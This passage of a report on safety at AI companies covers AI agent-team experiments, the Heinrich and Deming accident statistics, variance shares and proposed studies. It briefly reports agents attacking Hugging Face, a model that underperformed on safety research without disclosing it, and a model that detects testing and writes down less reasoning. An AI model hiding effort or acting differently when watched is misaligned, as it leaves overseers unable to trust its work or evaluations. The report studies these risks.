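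In another setting, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Some patients' details arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed to get such a patient an appointment in time, at least one agent knew all the relevant facts by the end, so better information alone would not have helped most of these patients. Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on what relatives said and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

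The right remedy depended on the cause of the failure, so a company that appointed a safety lead after every accident would sometimes be fixing the wrong thing. A lead that ranked jobs by value helped with the computing budget. But when agents arranged group meals and trips, letting only a lead place the order made no real difference. The agents were ordering before they had read each other's messages, and blocking orders until they had read them worked much better. With this block, Opus 5's teams honoured the neglected request in 73% of the cases they had previously failed, compared with 45% when they simply tried again.

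These comparisons favour the single agent because it receives every person's request directly, while team members have to pass requests on to one another. People in many real organisations also rely on one another for information, since the person who divides the work knows things nobody else does.

### Do these results apply to people?

The agents had no salaries, friendships or careers at stake, yet still none of them took responsibility. This kind of failure can therefore happen without greed or fear, and a company could not count on preventing it by hiring unselfish people. Research on people has produced similar findings. For example, employees are less likely to report a problem when they think colleagues also know about it.

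The size of the effect may be different in human organisations. Developers train these models to follow instructions closely, so an agent told to write one part of a program may ignore the rest more readily than a human engineer would. People also remember earlier projects, talk over lunch and worry about being blamed. The remedies may work less well on people too. An AI agent given the role of safety lead tends to carry it out as described, and in the experiment nobody could overrule it. A human safety lead might have to persuade a manager who wants to launch.

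An AI company could find out by repeating the experiment with its own engineers. It could hide a harmless fault in every test, name one person as responsible for the safety of the whole environment in a random half of the tests, and count how many teams in each half find the fault.

### When part of the staff is software

This would matter to AI companies even if none of it applied to people, because part of the "staff" whose judgment affects safety is now software. Models write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research. The trend extends well beyond these companies. Paliskara and colleagues cite a forecast that a single tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, would write more than 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026.

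A company that uses one model for much of its work has in effect hired the same employee thousands of times. Adding more copies to look for hazards helps little if they all miss the same things. But copies can behave differently when they receive different information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups of nine agents choosing between services did better when no two agents received the same number than when all nine did. Giving reviewing agents different instructions, or using models from different developers, may therefore catch more hazards than adding copies.

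Too little initiative is only one way a group of agents can fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated well, and a lead that helped them work together might have made the attack worse.

Some software staff may also hold back effort. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Making one agent responsible can reduce diffusion of responsibility, but it would not help if that agent is a copy of the one that holds back. A manager who receives a weak result cannot easily tell whether the problem was hard or the model did not try.

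Employers usually look for such faults in interviews, but interviews work poorly on a model that can detect them. Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can tell when someone is testing it, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, therefore concluded that its own tests were of limited use. The model also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier ones did, so the staff who monitor it have less to read.

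A trial period can reveal more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for very long tasks, saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and withdrew access. It then built new tests from those failures, improved its monitoring and restored limited access. The new tests should catch the kinds of failure that staff had noticed, but a model whose poor work was hard to notice could still pass them.

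## Whether safety can be divided between people and process

In the experiments with AI teams, the organisation mattered more than the model in one task and less in another. For human workplaces, people have still quoted single figures for the share of problems due to workers or to the system for almost a century, and the two most famous conflict. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in 1931 that unsafe acts by people caused 88% of industrial accidents. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who advised manufacturers in Japan and the United States, later estimated that 94% of troubles at work come from the system, which is management's responsibility.

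Neither Heinrich nor Deming measured what his figure seems to describe. Taken at face value, Heinrich's figure would mean that an AI company should worry mainly about whom it hires, and Deming's that it should worry mainly about how it organises the work.

### Heinrich's 88%

Heinrich blamed 88% of accidents on unsafe acts by workers and 10% on unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and he considered the other 2% unpreventable. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) traces the 88% to about 75,000 accident records, 12,000 from insurers' closed claims and 63,000 from factory owners.

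Heinrich's method contributed a lot to this result. He looked for the most immediate cause that would have been easy to prevent, and blamed either a person or a mechanical condition, never both. *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* gives the example of a worker who was hurt after removing the guard from a lathe's gears, against instructions. Insurers recorded this as a machine accident, but Heinrich thought the real cause was disregard of instructions. Another investigator might have asked why the worker removed the guard, and found that nobody could make the required number of parts with it on.

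Officials in Pennsylvania let investigators name more than one cause for an injury. Among nonfatal injuries there in 1953, investigators found hazardous conditions in 92% of cases and unsafe acts in 93%. In 1960, both figures were about 98% for nonfatal injuries in manufacturing. Because nearly every injury involved both, anyone who had to choose one cause for each could have blamed workers for almost all of the injuries or almost none.

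Nobody can check Heinrich's work, because his original data have disappeared. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that he had only the earlier editions to work from. The records were probably poor. Insurance claims rarely gave causes, and Heinrich called the accident data available from government labour departments "meager".

LoMastro, one of Heinrich's current defenders, says in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that a worker may act unsafely because of poor training or the wrong tools, and that Heinrich's figures were never meant as statistical data. Heinrich also wrote that management was best placed to prevent accidents and should take responsibility for doing so. This is a fair defence of Heinrich, but if his figures were not statistical data, the 88% cannot be treated as a measurement.

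### Deming's 94%

Deming separated "common causes", which affect everyone who does a job, from "special causes", which affect a particular worker or machine. If 20 drivers each damage about 2% of their parcels, the cause is probably common, such as weak packaging, and dismissing the driver with the worst month will not help. If one driver damages 10% month after month, the company should look at that driver or that truck. When Deming asked a manager at a trucking company how many of the 7,911 cases of missing or damaged goods at one terminal were the drivers' fault, the manager replied, "All of it" (*On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, 1975).

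A company can use charts of its own results to tell the two kinds of cause apart, but Deming's famous percentages were only an estimate. In 1975 he gave them as 85% and 15%, saying they showed only that system problems were much the larger in his experience. He expected the split to change as companies removed causes of either kind. In his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, the figures became 94% and 6%. The Deming Institute quotes him as introducing them with the words "I should estimate that in my experience". The blog post *Pick a Number* (2009) reports difficulty finding any empirical study that supported such a figure. One of Deming's followers replied that data from many organisations did support it, but did not present the data.

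The 6% includes faulty machines as well as workers' mistakes, although people often read it as the workers' share alone. The 94% also includes many human decisions. Deming's list of system faults begins with hasty design and inadequate tests of prototypes, which are mistakes by engineers and managers. This matters more in an AI company than in a car factory, because the staff whose judgment is in question design the tests. If an engineer leaves a test environment connected to the internet, Heinrich could call it an unsafe act and Deming could call it a fault of the system.

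Manuele describes a death in which the blame depends on the rule used to assign it. A plant had an ageing alarm for a toxic gas. Managers cut the maintenance staff by a third and declined to replace the alarm, and supervisors let people enter the area without first testing the air. The alarm failed, and a worker who had not tested the air died. Someone applying Heinrich's rule would probably blame the worker, while Manuele mainly blames the company's culture.

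Manuele sides with Deming, partly based on more than 1,700 investigation reports. But he found that about 80% of those reports had inadequate information about causes, so they are weak evidence for any percentage.

### Shares of variance

Researchers can compare many organisations and estimate how much of the difference in safety between them is associated with staff and how much with process, which avoids having to choose a cause for each accident. They usually report this as a share of variance, and several of the findings on personality and safety climate earlier in this report take this form.

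Variance measures how widely results are spread. For incidents, it is the average squared difference between each company's number and the mean. The table gives invented numbers of serious incidents a year for four types of company, with governance counted as part of process.

| | Weak process | Strong process | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless staff | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Careful staff | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
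| Average | 9 | 3.5 | 6.25 |

Suppose that the four types are equally common. They differ from the overall average of 6.25 by 3.75, 1.75, −0.25 and −5.25, and the average of the squares is about 11.19. This total has three parts:

total variance = staff variance + process variance + interaction variance

The averages for staff are 8 and 4.5. Each is 1.75 from the overall average, so the staff variance is 1.75², or about 3.06, which is 27% of the total. The averages for process are 9 and 3.5. Each is 2.75 from the overall average, so the process variance is about 7.56, or 68%. The remaining 0.56, or 5%, is the interaction, which arises because the effect of careful staff depends on the process.

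The shares of safety attributed to people and process change when some types of company become more common than others, so they do not establish that about a quarter of safety comes from people.

| Mix of companies | Staff share | Process share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types equally common | 27% | 68% | 5% |
| Nine in ten have careful staff | 9% | 90% | 2% |
| Nine in ten have strong process | 65% | 32% | 2% |
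| All have careful staff | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All have strong process | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(In each row, the other factor is evenly split, and some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

In every row, careful staff prevent two incidents a year where process is weak and five where it is strong. But their share of the variance ranges from 0% to 100%, because it also depends on how much staff differ between companies. If all companies have careful staff, the staff share is 0%. Even then, if a company with strong process replaced its careful staff with careless people, its incidents would rise from one a year to six.

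The interaction share can also mislead. In the first row, careful staff prevent two and a half times as many incidents under strong process as under weak process, yet the interaction share is only 5%.

### Lewontin's argument

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general point in 1974, during a dispute over whether schooling could do much to raise IQ scores. Some people had relied on heritability, the share of the variance in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of his paper, he objects that heritability does not show how much changing the environment could achieve. If it did, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable. Yet a special diet from birth largely prevents the brain damage that a normal diet causes in children with one such disorder, phenylketonuria.

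Lewontin calls a share of variance a "local" result because it describes one population at one time. To predict what a change will do, a researcher needs to know what happens under each combination of causes, as in the table of four company types. For example, Lewontin plotted the survival of larvae from various fruit fly strains at three temperatures. Many of the strains' lines crossed, so the ranking of the strains changed with temperature.

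He also warned that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. If all the invented companies hire careful staff, the average number of incidents falls from 6.25 to 4.5, but the variance between companies rises from about 11.2 to 12.25, because careful staff help the companies with strong process most.

When staff and process work together, there is no natural way to divide even one company's improvement between them. Lewontin compares this with building a wall. If two people each lay bricks, we can divide the credit by counting each person's bricks. But if one lays the bricks and the other prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar would be a silly way to divide it. Suppose a company with careless staff and weak process improves both, and its incidents fall from ten a year to one. The share credited to staff depends on which it changes first, though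 the final result is the same. If it changes its staff first, the new staff seem to prevent two of the nine incidents, or 22%. If it changes its process first, they seem to prevent five, or 56%.

Lewontin allows one exception, when each cause has the same effect regardless of the other. If careful staff prevented two incidents whatever process a company used, a researcher could measure that effect in one group of companies and apply it to another. The share of the variance due to staff would still depend on the mix of companies.

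Most philosophers of biology accept Lewontin's conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*. *Can ANOVA measure causal strength?* (Northcott, 2008) also argues that this type of analysis is poorly suited to ranking causes by importance. Neven Sesardic strongly disagrees, and others have defended more limited uses of heritability. The dispute is partly about how large interactions are in practice, which experiments can help to settle. If interactions were small in AI companies, careful staff would prevent about as many incidents in one company as in another. The aircraft carrier's rule that any sailor may halt flights suggests otherwise, because it makes a careful sailor much more useful.

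### What one more change would prevent

A manager could reply that this matters little in practice. Managers rarely need to know what fraction of safety comes from people, but they may well need to know how many incidents one more careful hire or one more stopping rule would prevent. These questions, which economists call marginal, have answers even when causes interact, as long as the starting point is clear.

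In the invented table, a company with careless staff and weak process prevents two incidents by improving its staff and four by improving its process. Improving its process prevents seven if its staff are already careful, and improving its staff prevents five if its process is already strong. So the best next step depends on what the company already has.

It also depends on cost, and a company that considers one change at a time can choose wrongly because the changes interact. Suppose that careful staff cost an extra $1 million a year and strong process an extra $3 million. Careful staff alone prevent two incidents a year, at $500,000 each, and strong process alone prevents four, at $750,000 each. Both together prevent nine for $4 million, or about $440,000 each. A company willing to pay up to $450,000 to prevent an incident would reject either change alone, although both together would be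 worth the money.

The table compares whole workforces, so a company cannot use it to estimate the effect of a single hire. That effect depends heavily on the job. A careful engineer might prevent a serious accident if their job includes approving the restart of tests after a break-in, but probably not if they work on billing software. A hire can also move risk from one company to another. If Anthropic recruits a careful engineer from OpenAI, Anthropic may have fewer incidents and OpenAI more, so the public could benefit much less than Anthropic does.

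Researchers in other industries have already measured the effect of adding a single safeguard. The Norwegian trial of the surgical checklist estimated how much the checklist reduced complications without determining what fraction of surgical safety comes from surgeons.

### Why nobody has the figures for AI companies

No table like the invented one exists for real AI companies, and comparing their records would not produce one. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so each of the four types might have one example or none. Any other difference between companies, such as their products or luck, would look like an effect of staff or process.

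Chance alone could hide a substantial difference. Of two companies with weak process, the one with careless staff might average ten incidents a year and the one with careful staff eight. If incidents occur independently, the careful company would have more incidents than the careless one in about 28% of years. Researchers would need about 35 years of records from both companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. AI agents changed so much in 2026 alone that the early records would be of little use by the end.

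Real incidents are rarer than this, and companies differ in the share they find and disclose. If the careful company detects and reports 90% of its eight incidents and the careless one 40% of its ten, the public will hear of about seven at the careful company and four at the careless one, so the careful company will look less safe.

Staff also choose where to work. Lewontin describes the same difficulty with animals, which may seek out cooler places if they tolerate heat badly. If careful people join companies with strong process and avoid the others, the only types of company left to compare will be those with ten incidents and those with one. A researcher could then attribute the whole difference of nine to staff or to process, and the data would fit both explanations equally well. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in signatures on the July letter may partly reflect this sorting.

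The last problem is that staff write much of the process, and even a perfect record of who worked where would not solve it. At the NUMMI car plant, Toyota brought in a system it had developed elsewhere, so the returning workers could not have created it. At AI companies, however, researchers design the tests, engineers choose the alarms, and David Robinson helped to draft OpenAI's safety framework. If careful staff turn a weak process into a strong one, they prevent nine incidents instead of two. A researcher who compared only companies with equally good processes would miss most of that benefit.

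Process also affects how careful people are. An engineer who has to explain every dismissed alarm in writing will probably become more careful. The same person might then be judged careless before the rule and careful after it.

### Studies that could help

Companies could still learn a good deal by comparing their own teams, shifts and individual decisions, because there are far more of these than there are companies for the public to compare.

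AI companies could begin by reporting near misses to a shared outside body. Since the 1970s, American airline staff have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. AI companies would need a common definition of a near miss, such as any case in which an agent gained access that nobody had given it, and would have to report how many hours their agents worked. The outside body could correct for uneven detection by secretly planting harmless breaches. If one company found 18 of 20 and another found eight, dividing their reported incidents by 0.9 and 0.4 would give a fairer comparison. The correction would work only if real breaches were about as hard to find as the planted ones.

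Research on safety climate has mostly measured climate and accidents at about the same time, a weakness that repeated staff surveys would help address. A researcher could ask the same teams every three months whether they felt able to stop risky work, then check whether the answers predicted near misses over the next three months, after adjusting for each team's earlier near misses. The survey should also follow people who leave, since the remaining staff can look less worried if the most worried have resigned.

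When a company changes a safety rule, it can measure how much difference the change makes. OpenAI, for example, could publish how quickly staff stopped work after severe alerts before and after it adopted its 30-minute rule. But it introduced the rule after a very bad month, when staff would probably have become more cautious anyway, so the comparison couldn't isolate the rule's effect. A company with 40 research teams could do better by introducing its next rule in 20 of them, chosen at random, and in the others two months later. It should count the harmless tests that teams stopped as well as the dangerous ones, because a rule that made teams stop every test would otherwise look perfect.

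The same trial could show whether a rule helps careful teams more than careless ones, but detecting that difference takes about four times as many teams as detecting an average effect of the same size. A single company might have too few teams, which is a reason for several companies to run the same trial and combine their results.

Past alarms could be the best evidence about individual judgment. An auditor could take a random sample of them, including those that staff dismissed, and give outside engineers only the information that staff had at the time. If most of the engineers would also have let the work continue, replacing the original staff would probably have made little difference. The auditor could also give half the engineers the company's old instructions and the other half a clear stopping rule, to see how much the rule changed their decisions. However, engineers reading a file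 have no colleagues waiting to launch, so they may be more willing to stop the work than they would be on the job.

On-call rotas provide a more realistic test. Alarms go to whoever is on duty, so over a year engineers on similar shifts should receive similar alarms, almost as if at random. If some engineers stop far more dangerous tests than others, without stopping many more harmless ones, that is good evidence that individual judgment matters under that company's rules. If they all respond similarly, the company would probably gain more by changing the rules than by changing who is on the rota. An outside body should hold the individual results, because engineers who expected their manager to see them might start stopping tests to improve their scores.
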